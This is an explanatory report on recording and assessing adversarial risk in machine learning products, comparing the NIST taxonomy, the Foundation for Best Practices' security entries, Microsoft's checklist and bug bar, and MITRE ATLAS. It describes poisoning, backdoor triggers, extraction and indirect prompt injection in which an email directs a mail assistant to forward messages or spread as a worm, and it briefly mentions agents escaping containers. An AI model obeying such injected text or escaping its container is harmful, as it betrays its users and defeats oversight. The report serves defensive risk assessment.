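# Documenting and assessing adversarial risk in machine learning products

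## Attacks on machine learning products and the documents that record them

A machine learning product, such as a spam filter, face recognition gate or chatbot, contains a model that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Outsiders can often access the examples, inputs and outputs, so they can attack the product without breaking into a computer. Adversarial risk is the chance that someone will deliberately manipulate, degrade or steal from a machine learning product, and the consequences if they do.

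Companies, regulators and AI laboratories record adversarial risk in several kinds of document, from a single line on a form to a full analysis of one system. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report that more than 11,000 research papers on the subject appeared between 2021 and July 2024. NIST, the US government's standards agency, published their work in March 2025 as AI 100-2e2025 to give people who write standards and guides a common vocabulary.

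### A phishing filter under attack

Suppose a company uses a filter to catch phishing in its incoming email. Engineers labelled old messages as phishing or legitimate and trained a model on them. The model scores each new message, and the filter quarantines any that score above a set threshold. Staff can report phishing messages that get through, and every week the engineers retrain the model with the new mail and the reports. The attacker is outside the company, can send as much mail as they like, and may have an account at another firm that bought the same filter.

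The most obvious attack is evasion, which alters an input at the time of use so that the model gives a wrong output. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) states this as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, written as a list of numbers, C the classifier and δ the attacker's change. The attacker looks for the smallest δ such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x), while x + δ remains a valid input. Two research teams demonstrated such attacks on simple spam classifiers in 2004, as Vassilev and colleagues recount, and the work on deep networks that classify images came about a decade later. On an image, a small δ means that a person sees no difference. A phishing email does not need to resemble an earlier one, but it must be an actual message, not just a list of numbers that fools the model, and it must reach the inbox and still persuade somebody to click. Cavallaro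 and De Cristofaro call attacks that meet such conditions realisable.

An outsider can find a working change by trial and error. An attacker who sees the filter's score can estimate which edits lower it, while one who sees only the verdict has to probe along the boundary between the two classes. Recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers have also used cruder methods, getting images past a commercial detector of phishing webpages by cropping, masking or blurring them.

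Poisoning means altering training data or the model itself so that the model later misbehaves, and the weekly retraining gives attackers a chance to do this. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison Google's spam classifier so that it would let later malicious messages through. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues had designed an attack to make a spam filter block legitimate mail instead. They wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it would treat ordinary words as signs of spam and quarantine so many honest messages that it became useless. They made the strong assumption that the attacker knew the training data, the features and the algorithm. Formally, poisoning is a nested optimisation problem. The defender chooses the model parameters that minimise error on the clean and poisoned examples together, and the attacker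 chooses the poisoned examples so that those parameters do badly on the attacker's targets.

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that leaves the filter's performance on ordinary mail unchanged. The attacker gets messages containing a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the footer, into the training data with the label "legitimate". The retrained filter then passes any message with that phrase. In this example, the attacker writes the messages but the company decides the labels. Researchers call poisoning under that restriction "clean-label", and clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than backdoors where the attacker also controls the labels.

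Extraction is copying a model, or approximating it, by querying it. To copy an email filter, an attacker can send test messages to their own account, note which ones the filter stops, and train a substitute on the results. Vassilev and colleagues cite proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive, but a rough copy is enough for many purposes. Researchers trained such a "shadow" model of Proofpoint's email protection system, studied it, and used what they learned to evade the real one. This was a demonstration, and no criminal attack followed from it, but it shows why a company with no trade secret to guard might still care about extraction, since attackers can use the copy to practice evading the original.

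Inference and inversion attacks use a model's outputs to learn who or what was in its training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a particular email and wants to know whether the model was trained on it, which might reveal that a certain firm had fallen for a certain fraud. One of the least computationally demanding methods relies on training lowering the model's error on its training examples. The attacker computes the model's error on the email and guesses that the email was in the training data if the error is below a threshold, commonly the average error on training examples. Property inference targets broader facts about the training data, such as the share of emails that came from banks. Inversion produces a typical member of a class, something like an average phishing message, but cannot directly recover the training records.

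Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record in the data, protects against membership inference and data reconstruction. It gives no guarantee against extraction, and several studies found that it failed to stop property inference. A document that lists differential privacy as a control (a measure that lowers a risk) therefore has to specify which attack it is meant to control.

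Products built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose the company gives its staff an assistant that reads and summarises their mail and can send replies. The model receives its instructions and the mail as one stretch of text and has no secure way to tell them apart. The injection is direct when the user types the hostile text, and indirect when the model reads it in a document, email or web page. In indirect injection, the user is often the victim. An email could contain instructions to forward certain messages to the attacker, or to send copies of the malicious email to everyone in the contact list, so that it spreads as a worm. Current defences do not stop every technique, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers may have to assume that injection will succeed and limit what the model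 can then do.

### How the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions, including the type of system, the stage of the life cycle and the attacker's goal. The system may be predictive, like the filter, or generative, like the assistant, and the attack may take place during training or deployment. The attacker may aim to break availability (the service stops being usable), integrity (the system gives the output the attacker wants) or privacy. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal for generative systems, misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions to produce harmful output. Extraction counts under privacy because the field uses "privacy" for the confidentiality of models as well as of people.

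The fourth dimension, capability, is what the attacker can control. For predictive systems, the capabilities are control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, its source code, and the inputs at the time of use, as well as the ability to send queries. For generative systems, they also include "resource control", the power to change a document or web page that the model will read. The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the replies to their queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but testers assume them to see how a defence performs in the worst case.

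The attacks on the company's email fall out like this:

| Attack | Stage | Goal | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | The message; for black-box versions, queries |
| Poisoning with ordinary words | Training | Availability | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Training, then deployment | Integrity | Part of the training data and the later message |
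| Extraction | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Membership inference | Deployment | Privacy | Queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | A resource that the model reads |

Each class also has an identifier that a risk record can cite, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Anyone copying identifiers should check them against the body of the text, because NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on page x, where the index begins.

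The taxonomy lists attacks without identifying which ones matter for a particular product. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation will accept, because they consider it too dependent on the application. They also deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to build or use a system in light of the attacks. Hardly any outsider can poison the filter if the vendor trained it once on a fixed and well-guarded collection of mail, but if it retrains every week on incoming mail, anyone with an email address has some control over its training data. The entry for poisoning is the same in both cases, and only somebody who knows the product can say which one applies. The owner also has to consider attacks outside the taxonomy. For example, breaking into a server and stealing the model file is an ordinary cyberattack,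 which Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies.

### Risk and what is left of it

Deciding which attacks matter requires a notion of risk. NIST's general guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30, uses threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. Risk combines likelihood, the chance that someone exploits a weakness, with impact, the harm to the organisation's work if they do. A backdoor in the phishing filter may be unlikely but very harmful, while a single evasive message is almost certain but usually does little harm. Records must therefore include both likelihood and impact for readers to rank these attacks.

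Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. One of the definitions on NIST's glossary page *residual risk* counts only the risk left after an organisation has both documented and carried out its responses.

Controls seldom remove all the risk of attacks on a model, and the risk that remains is hard to measure. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's aim. This rate is easily mistaken for the likelihood that an attacker will succeed, which also depends on the number of attempts. If new controls reduce the success rate of evasion to 1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 variants can still expect ten to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The success rate may also rise after testing, because most defences rest on experiment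 rather than proof and attackers adapt. One research team designed attacks around 13 published defences and got past all of them. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

### Four ways to write it down

A templated entry is a prewritten instruction, in a guideline or form, to assess one named risk. The wording is the same for every product. The person responsible for the product uses what they know about it to write a short assessment of that risk.

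A control checklist starts from defences. An assessor compares the product with a list of measures, such as query limits or checks on where training data came from, and marks each one as present or missing, which produces a list of gaps.

To produce a risk score, people give ratings or answer a questionnaire, and a formula or table turns their responses into a number or rank that the organisation can use to sort its risks. NIST's guide includes sample tables and assessment scales for this.

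A threat model is an analysis of one particular system and has to start from a description of it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* has practitioners ask what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job. They finish with a set of threats to that system and typically, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, a prioritised list of security improvements. The four kinds overlap in practice, since a threat model can contain scores and a template can call for a threat model.

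A threat model commonly describes a system with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data that moves between them. For the filter, the outside parties are the senders and the staff, the processes are scoring and retraining, and the stores hold the training messages and the model. The analyst marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Mail crosses one boundary when it enters from the internet and another, which is easier to overlook, when the engineers add it to the training set. The analyst then checks each element of the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six threat types set out in Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege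 (gaining permissions one should not have). Microsoft used to have its engineers brainstorm threats from a diagram and found that they did much better with some structure. The analyst can find poisoning by looking for tampering with the training set, and membership inference by looking for information disclosure in the model's answers. Evasion is harder to match to a STRIDE category because the attacker changes only their own email.

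## The 25 security entries of the Foundation for Best Practices in Machine Learning

*Technical Best Practices* (2021), published by the Foundation for Best Practices in Machine Learning in Leiden, the Netherlands, has 25 security entries in Section 17, all following a template. In her conference talk for the Foundation, *Pragmatic Advice for Implementing Responsible Machine Learning*, Misheva described its members as volunteers from data science, engineering, law and other fields who wanted to help close the gap between ethical principles and daily practice. They released version 1.0.0 of the document on 19 May 2021 under a licence that lets anyone use and adapt it.

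Each entry has a number, a name, a "Control" and an "Aim". The Control is an instruction to the team, and the Aim gives the reason for it, often as a risk the team runs by ignoring it. Some Controls include measures that lower a risk, but the word "Control" here means the instruction itself. Sixteen of the 25 Controls use the words "document and assess", and three more use "document, assess and control". The Foundation wrote the entries for the team behind a single product. It defines "product" as the whole technical system, from the data and the model to the screens people use and the procedures around them, so a team can record an attack on a database or a clerk as well as one on the model.

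Four entries belong to product definition, fourteen to exploration and development, four to production, and three to what the Foundation calls confidence and trust. Roughly, the team first works out who would want to attack the product, then where it is weak, then how well its defences work.

### Who would want to attack

Suppose an insurer plans a model that flags motor claims as possible fraud. The team can work through the four entries on product definition before the model exists. For Exfiltration Attacks (17.1.1), it considers whether the product's data or intellectual property would be worth stealing. The data would be, because claims files contain addresses, injuries and bank details. For Evasion Attacks (17.1.2), it considers who would gain from manipulated outputs. Targeted Sabotage (17.1.3) covers harm to particular people, such as a shopkeeper whose claims are all flagged because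 a rival manipulated the model. Performance Degradation Attack (17.1.4) covers whether making the model worse, for everyone or for one group, would do harm.

Because these questions start from motive, a product manager with no training in machine learning can answer them while the design is still easy to change, for example by not collecting the bank details.

Evasion Attacks (17.1.2) first requires the team to record whether "Product Subjects gain advantage from evading and/or manipulating the Product Outputs". Product Subjects are the people or things that the data describes, here the claimants, and a dishonest claimant gains if the model passes the claim. The team then considers whether "adversarial actors stand to gain advantage" by using the outputs to manipulate the subjects. For example, a crooked adviser might get honest claims flagged and then sell the claimants help with their appeals,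 an attack that a team thinking only about the insurer's losses could easily miss.

The first question has nearly the same answer for every product. If a product makes decisions that matter to people, some of them would gain from a different decision, so lenders, employers and exam boards would all answer "yes". The Foundation does not ask how much those people would gain, how many of them there are, or how much money or effort an attack would take. A team needs those facts to tell a product under constant attack from one that nobody attacks.

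The Aim of 17.1.2 also oddly narrows the scope to "malicious and nefarious motives". A claimant who writes "sore neck" because they have heard that the word "whiplash" triggers an inspection is evading the model, but may see nothing nefarious in it. Neither question fits people who attack a product to show that they can, like the researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter.

### Where the product is weak

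The Foundation is much more specific in Data Poisoning Assessment (17.2.1). The team has to document and assess "the ease and extent with which adversarial actors may influence training data", and the Control lists the possible routes: raw data, annotation, new data points, data-gathering systems such as sensors, metadata, and combinations of these. All of them would apply to the insurer. Claimants supply the photographs. Adjusters decide which old claims count as fraud, so a bribed adjuster can change the labels. Any policyholder can add data points by making claims. Some cars carry a box that reports speed and braking, and the owner can tamper with it. The time and place attached to a photograph are metadata, and are easy to falsify.

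This entry's Aim is also unusually informative. It describes how an attacker may plant "hard to detect triggers" (the backdoors discussed earlier), add noise or obscure information, and so leave the model open to later evasion, sabotage or degradation. This is the start of an attack path, a sequence of steps that ends in harm, with each step making the next possible. The team does not have to write down the rest of the path, such as who would plant the trigger, how it would survive the insurer's data checks, and who would later submit the claim that sets it off.

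A team could answer "ease and extent" with numbers, such as the share of training claims from accounts less than a year old, or how many false claims it took to shift the model in a trial. It could also write "moderate". The team has to add protective measures only if the answers amount to "an elevated risk", and the Foundation does not define "elevated".

The Foundation also recommends guarding against poisoning by testing the product on public datasets with well-known error rates, or by publishing the product's own results (17.2.2). The team and outsiders can then notice if the model does worse than it should. This would help against poisoning that lowers the model's overall performance, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged.

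The entries on theft use "exfiltration" both for taking data and for copying a model. Data Exfiltration Susceptibility (17.2.3) largely corresponds to inference and inversion attacks. The team considers whether outputs leak inputs, whether the model has memorised training data, and whether the stored model contains such data by design, as a nearest-neighbour model does because it simply keeps its training examples. Model Exfiltration Susceptibility (17.2.4) corresponds to extraction. Exfiltration Defence (17.2.5) then offers one list of remedies for both:

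- make the attack computationally expensive;
- put less information in the outputs;
- add noise, with techniques such as differential privacy;
- limit queries;
- change the model's architecture.

The single list is a mistake because an insurer that adopts differential privacy may protect its claimants' privacy and still have its model extracted, while its record shows exfiltration as dealt with.

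Adversarial Input Susceptibility (17.2.6) covers inputs that someone has manipulated at the time of use. The wording is broad enough to include prompt injection, which has no entry of its own in Section 17. If the insurer used a language model to read claimants' letters, a letter with hidden instructions would be a manipulated input. But the remedies in 17.2.6 are a fuller internal representation of the data and the transformation or cleaning of inputs. They don't include limits on what the model can do once it has obeyed the letter, though Vassilev and colleagues suggest such limits may be necessary.

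Three entries on "general susceptibility" (17.2.11 to 17.2.13) cover what attackers can learn from logs and confidence scores, properties such as overfitting that make a model easier to exploit, and the team's ability to notice strange behaviour. The last of the fourteen, Open Source and Transfer Learning Vulnerability (17.2.14), concerns models the team takes from elsewhere and adapts. Such a model may contain malicious behaviour that somebody inserted earlier, and an attacker can study the public original at leisure.

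### What depends on the motive question

Five entries apply, in whole or in part, only when a team has found enough motive for an attack. Four require "sufficient potential motive" or "motives", and the fifth requires high motive and risk.

| Entry | Condition | What the team can skip otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering Susceptibility (17.2.7) | Sufficient motive | Checking whether tailored inputs get past the filters that screen data before it reaches the model |
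| Training Susceptibility (17.2.8) | Sufficient motive | Checking for tampering with the training settings or with the split between training and test data; stricter access control on training |
| Adversarial Example Susceptibility (17.2.9) | Sufficient motive | Looking for kinds of input that the model has seldom or never seen; specific protection, such as training on attacked examples |
| Adversarial Defence (17.2.10) | Sufficient motive and susceptibility | Tests for outside influence on data, reproducibility, additional types of input, periodic cleaning of models and data |
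| Periodic Review and Validation (17.3.2) | High motive and risk | Stricter and more frequent reviews |

A team that wrongly finds no motive for an attack still has to do the general checks on poisoning, theft and manipulated inputs, but it skips the detailed tests and most of the defences. The insurer's team would check whether someone could fool the model in general, but would not search for the unusual claims on which the model is easiest to fool.

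There is a reasonable case for a filter of this kind, because testing a model against attacks and retraining it on the results takes time and computing power, and the Foundation wants organisations of any size to be able to use its guideline. A small team whose model sorts holiday photographs has more important work to do. The case is much weaker for 17.2.8, which concerns access control on training. Access control takes little time or computing power, and it protects against insiders, whose motives have little to do with the definition of the product, so an engineer with a grudge might sabotage the photograph sorter as readily as the fraud model.

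The Foundation does not define "sufficient" or state who decides. Since almost any important product gives somebody a motive, a team can justify either answer. Motives also change. A claimant gains little by fooling the insurer's model while it only sorts files for human adjusters, but gains the whole payment if the insurer later pays unflagged claims automatically. The Foundation expects teams to revisit each phase often, but Section 17 does not specify a date or event at which they must reconsider the motive question.

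### Defences in production

IT Security (17.3.1) gives the team little instruction. The Control begins "Traditional IT security practices are referred to" and then lists threats, such as malicious insiders and denial of service, together with a defence, hardened and isolated systems. The Foundation names no standard for the team to follow.

Input and Output Vulnerability (17.3.3) is more helpful because it turns the team's attention away from the model. The Foundation calls direct manipulation of outputs, where it is possible, the simplest and cheapest attack and the hardest to detect. It offers no evidence for this ranking, but the general point is sound, since a clerk who can change "flagged" to "clear" in the claims database doesn't need to fool the model.

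Defense Strength Assessment (17.3.4) requires the team to judge how well "all layers of defense" would hold up and to identify "the weakest links". The Aim is to "build defense in depth", which means using several defences so that one can fail without disaster. Of the entries in Section 17, this one comes closest to addressing residual risk.

"Layers" and "links" are different arrangements of defences. Suppose the insurer has three defences, which stop 90%, 80% and 50% of attempts. If they are layers, a false claim has to pass all three, and if they also fail independently, it succeeds 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5). If they are links, each guards a separate way in, so an attacker chooses the weakest and succeeds half the time. The team would record the same strengths and weaknesses on the form in both cases. To tell the two arrangements apart, it needs to know how data moves through the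 system. A data-flow diagram could show this, but Section 17 has no entry for drawing one.

The team also has nowhere to record what it decided to do about the weakest link. The insurer could legitimately replace the 50% defence, add another behind it or accept the losses. An auditor reading the answer a year later would want to know which option the insurer chose and who authorised it.

### Harm to groups, trust and tired operators

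The Foundation makes teams consider harm beyond their own organisation, which they can easily overlook when assessing an attack. For Performance Degradation Attack (17.1.4), the team considers harm to a particular group, society, the organisation and the field of machine learning. The Aim covers people's physical, financial, social and psychological wellbeing.

Attention to groups matters because an average can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose 2% of the insurer's claimants live in one district, and an attacker poisons the training data to raise the model's error rate for them from 5% to 40%. The overall error rate rises by only 0.02 × 35, or 0.7 percentage points, which the engineers might mistake for normal monthly variation. A team that had recorded this risk at the start would know to measure errors by district.

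The last three entries concern people's reactions to attacks and to the product itself. Under Trust Erosion (17.4.1), the team assesses how a successful attack would affect trust in the product and prepares a strategy for that case. Confidence (17.4.2) covers users and staff who trust the product too much or too little. The Foundation notes that people who trust it too little overrule it in unexpected ways, while people who trust it too much scrutinise it less, so they are less likely to catch an attack. Overconfidence is therefore a security weakness. A good product may make it worse, since adjusters who have seen the model get a thousand claims right will not check the next one closely.

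Warning Fatigue (17.4.3) is about people who see so many alerts that they start to ignore them. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 honest claims a day and one attack a week, and its detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest claims. Staff would see 100 false alerts a day, or more than 700 for each real one. They would soon stop looking, and the detector would protect very little despite its low error rates. Under the Control, the team must assess how often alerts occur and adjust the thresholds. But raising a threshold to reduce alerts also lets more attacks through, which conflicts with the requirement in 17.2.13 to improve detection. A team that fills in the two entries separately may never notice this trade-off.

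### What the form leaves out

Section 17 has no field for a rating. Its entries use words such as "ease", "degree" and "elevated", but the Foundation supplies no scale for judging them, so a reader of the insurer's 25 answers could not tell whether to deal first with bribed adjusters or with copied models. The Safety section that follows is better in this respect, because in Forecast Failure Modes (18.2.1) the team ranks everything that could go wrong by likelihood and severity and deals with the risks in that order.

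A team could include attacks in that ranking. The Foundation partly anticipates this, since another Safety entry, Graceful Failure (18.4.2), covers failures "whether caused by attack or not". But the Safety section is about harm to the people and surroundings where the product operates. Extraction would fit poorly there, because someone who copies the insurer's model may harm only the insurer.

The entries also have no place for test evidence, so a team that spent a month attacking its own model can give the same answer to 17.2.9 as a team that only briefly discussed the matter. They also omit residual risk, perhaps because the Foundation defines security as being "free from adversarial danger, threat or attacks". No product on the open internet meets that definition, and a team that took it literally would have no remaining danger to record.

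The Aims could have made up for some of this by explaining what each answer is for, but 23 of the 25 end with the purpose to "highlight associated risks that might occur in the Product Lifecycle", which would suit any entry on any subject. Five entries in a row, 17.2.10 to 17.2.14, have the same Aim word for word, although their subjects range from defensive measures to open-source models. In 17.1.3 and 17.3.1, the Aim repeats the Control. The same thing happens in 18.4.3, on kill switches, so the cause is probably careless copying. Still, a team that wants to know why Targeted Sabotage is worth its time will find the instruction repeated and no reason given.

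The companion guideline, the Foundation for Best Practices in Machine Learning's *Organisation Best Practices* (2021), includes some of the missing fields at the organisation level. Managers appoint an owner for each product (3.1.4). Managers and the product's staff assign it risk values and classifications (3.1.12), a management committee approves these (3.1.13), and the staff keep them under review (3.1.14). The team documents the findings of regular safety assessments, and managers review them (5.7.3). A department independent of the team validates the product (6.1). Section 10 covers how to report incidents and what staff should learn from them.

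An organisation that followed both guidelines would know who was responsible for the fraud model and how risky it considered the model as a whole. It still might not know who should deal with bribed adjusters, or by when, because the guidelines assign an owner and a risk value to the product rather than to each attack. The guidelines are also inconsistent in their terms. The technical guideline's definition of "Product Manager" refers to a "Design Owner" and a "Run Owner" in entries 3.1.4 and 3.1.7 of the other guideline, but those entries are about Product Owners and Product Teams.

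### After version 1.0.0

The Foundation knew that its entries were short on method. In the introduction to the part on product management, it wrote that it had left out specific frameworks and types of analysis, and promised them in a later "implementation document", along with a "granular question set for each section". Such questions might have fixed many of the problems in Section 17, for instance by defining what makes a motive sufficient. It is unclear whether the document was ever published. Web searches find neither the document nor any version of the best practices after 1.0.0, but the Foundation also set up a wiki for supporting material and may have published additions there.

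In August 2021, the Foundation's chairperson, Franse, sent both guidelines to NIST, which was collecting views on a framework for managing AI risk (*Comments in response to RFI*, Franse, 2021). For the attacks themselves, he referred NIST to the agency's own draft taxonomy and to a paper in which the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning analyses risk across a typical nine-stage workflow. A team could sensibly read the 25 entries alongside a catalogue of attacks.

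Evidence that anyone used the entries is harder to find. Franse named no organisation that had adopted them, and neither did Misheva in the summary of her talk. A blogger wrote in Data Science Central's *Ethical AI* that the guide could be useful "as an overall checklist", which shows that somebody outside the Foundation had noticed it but not that any team had filled it in. No adopter has been publicly identified since, although companies seldom publish their internal risk forms and some may have used the entries privately. Franse saw little pressure on companies to take up work of this kind, and wrote that building trust into a system often gives way to getting the product to market faster.

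## Control checklists from Microsoft and MITRE

The Foundation's entries leave each team to decide what a good answer looks like. A control checklist specifies the measures a product should have, so the assessor only has to check whether they are in place. Microsoft released one such checklist, its AI security risk assessment, on 9 December 2021, after a survey of 28 organisations suggested that few had the tools to secure their machine learning systems. The checklist is still on the company's documentation site in 2026.

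Microsoft adapted the controls in ISO 27001:2013, a widely used international standard for information security, to each stage of building and running an AI system. It did this rather than create a new process because it thought security staff were already overwhelmed. An organisation should have a working security programme before it starts, and should repeat the assessment regularly to track its progress. At the launch, Jack Molloy, a security engineer at Boston Consulting Group, wrote that his firm already followed best practices found in the framework. This is more evidence of use than there is for the Foundation's entries, although a firm can follow the practices without carrying out the assessment.

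### Sixteen controls, from data collection to recovery

The assessment has 16 controls: five for data collection, two for data processing, four for model training, two for deployment, and one each for monitoring, incident management and recovery. The first eleven apply before the model goes into use. Microsoft chose this emphasis deliberately, arguing that people who concentrate on academic attacks against models oversimplify the problem and neglect the supply chain and management around the models.

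This emphasis leaves little coverage of attacks made through queries. Microsoft mentions rate limits and differential privacy when it introduces likelihood and severity, but none of the 16 controls includes either. A company could satisfy all 16 and still answer unlimited queries from someone copying its model. The list also has no control for prompt injection.

Each item has an objective, a threat statement, a control and guidance. The first, "data sources", looks like this:

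| Part | Content for "data sources" |
|---|---|
| Objective (shared by all of data collection) | Ensure the integrity of the data that AI systems use |
| Threat statement | Data from untrusted sources may contain sensitive personal data, harm the model's performance or break compliance rules |
| Control | Collect data from trusted sources and keep a list of them; managers approve exceptions case by case, and the organisation documents them |
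| Guidance | Review and clean the data, keep a record of its source with it, give it an owner, audit its collection, and treat data that the model met in use as new data |

The last piece of guidance is the most useful for the phishing filter described earlier, which its engineers retrain every week on incoming mail. Microsoft warns them not to assume that this mail is safe to train on just because the filter has already processed it. An assessor who asked about this assumption would find how an outsider could poison the filter.

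The company could still satisfy the control without closing that route. The mail comes from strangers, not a trusted source, but a manager could approve it as an exception because a phishing filter has to learn from real phishing. Once someone documents the approval, the assessor would mark the control as present. The guidance on reviewing and cleaning the data might help, but Microsoft does not describe how to recognise a poisoned message, and an attacker would write one to look ordinary.

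The threat statement also doesn't mention an attacker. It covers privacy, performance and compliance together, so an assessor who has checked only for personal data and missing licences might reasonably consider the item complete.

Microsoft drafted some of the other items less carefully. The control for model versioning reads "Models are continuously retrained as new training data flows into training pipelines", which describes a practice that exposes a model to poisoning. The guidance contains the useful instruction, which is to give every newly trained model its own version number. One piece of guidance on security testing, apparently a finding from a failed audit, reads "Formal acceptance testing criteria haven't been defined and documented", so an assessor who answered "yes" to it would be recording the lack of criteria as a strength.

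### Severity levels and the starter matrix

Unlike the Foundation, Microsoft supplies a scale. It recommends that organisations rate each control by the effect on the business of not having it, and suggests five levels:

| Level | Suggested conditions (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| Critical | The model uses sensitive personal, classified or regulated data; a compromise would badly damage operations; people could be hurt or killed; the model supports critical infrastructure |
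| High | The model uses sensitive personal or confidential data; a compromise would do large but limited damage; the application is business-critical |
| Medium | Some of the training data is sensitive; a compromise would affect models in production; the application is for business but not critical; the model is not in production but holds information about models that are |
| Low | The model is not in production and holds no information about models that are; the training data is not used in production |
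| Informational | The data is unclassified and from a vetted source; the model is not in production |

The levels overlap. The phishing filter qualifies as both critical and high because it reads staff mail, which contains sensitive personal data. The conditions also describe the model and its data rather than the controls, so a team that applied them literally would give all 16 controls the same rating and would not learn which to put in place first.

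For attacks, Microsoft offers a separate matrix "to get organizations started":

| Attack | Impact | Likelihood | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | High | Low | Low |
| Inversion | High | Medium | Medium |
| Evasion | Medium | High | High |
| Inference | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Extraction | Low | High | High |

Microsoft explains that likelihood depends on whether attackers can reach the model and whether techniques for the attack are available. It does not define exploitability, and the exploitability column adds no information because it repeats the likelihood rating in all five rows.

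The larger weakness is that the matrix gives each attack type a single rating for all products. A low likelihood rating for poisoning may suit a model that never retrains, but not the phishing filter. Inversion has a high impact if it reveals the face of someone enrolled in a face recognition system, but inverting the phishing filter would expose nothing as sensitive.

Extraction is harder to rate because much of its harm comes later. A low impact rating may be right for a model that sorts support tickets, but it is clearly wrong for a lender whose scoring model is its main trade secret. Even a copy of the phishing filter would help attackers practise evasion, and a matrix that rates extraction and evasion in separate rows has no place to record an attack that combines them.

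Microsoft advises organisations to fill in a similar matrix with the help of security architects, machine learning engineers and members of an AI red team (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf). This is good advice because the engineers know how often the model is retrained and on what data, the architects know who can reach it, and the red team knows which attacks have worked. But a hurried team can copy the five rows, and a later reader couldn't tell that it had, since the matrix has no column for reasons.

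### A bug bar for reported weaknesses

Microsoft has a companion document, called a bug bar, for weaknesses that somebody has already found. It is a table that staff use to decide how serious a reported bug is and which bugs to fix first. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote the first version for machine learning, which described nine deliberate attacks, with examples, but gave no severity levels. A security team might not recognise some of these as attacks, for example submitting antivirus software as malware so that a model learns to block it.

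The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of vulnerabilities in the company's products, now publishes a version with severity levels. In that version, Microsoft makes the severity of an attack depend on its consequences, on the use of the model or on how confidential the target is:

| Vulnerability | What decides the severity | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or evasion | Whether the attacker can take another user's data or use their privileges, and whether that user has to click on anything | Critical (no click), Important (one or more clicks) |
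| Poisoning | Whether the model affects people other than the attacker | Critical, Low |
| Model stealing | How confidential the model is | Critical, Important, Low |
| Training data reconstruction | How confidential the training data is | Important, Moderate, Low |
| Membership inference | How confidential the training data is | Moderate, Low |

The bug bar avoids much of the trouble with the starter matrix. The matrix rates the impact of extraction as low for every product, but the bug bar rates the theft of a confidential model as critical and the theft of a public one as low. Staff who use the bug bar also consider how easy the weakness is to exploit.

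The bug bar also has a gap in how it handles evasion. If an attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft classes the weakness as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. An altered phishing email that gets past a filter seems to belong in that class, because it doesn't take anyone's data or use anyone's privileges. The most obvious attack on the filter would then have no severity level, even though the filter's whole purpose is to classify emails correctly. The bug bar suits assistants that can read and send a user's mail much better than it suits classifiers.

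### The ATLAS catalogue

Microsoft's assessment starts from defences, so a team can work through it without learning much about attacks. The team can look them up in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. ATLAS developed from a threat matrix that Microsoft and MITRE released together, and it follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks.

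Each column of the ATLAS matrix is a tactic, a goal an attacker has at some stage of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. The column lists techniques for reaching that goal, some of which are divided into sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations and case studies. The case studies describe how attackers or researchers combined several techniques against a real system, so a team can see an attack as a sequence of steps, which a checklist does not show.

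ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 13 case studies at its launch in June 2021. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, from the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025.

The present total is probably higher. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with 16 companies, which finished a phase of research with the April 2026 updates, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They give no overall total, and some of these additions may already be in the November count. Many of the additions concern language models and agents, which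 are AI systems that take actions with little supervision. *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned reference page, says the February 2026 release added entries on publishing poisoned tools for agents to use and on agents escaping from their containers to the computers that run them. The page warns that its version numbers and counts come mainly from Vectra AI, so it does not independently confirm them.

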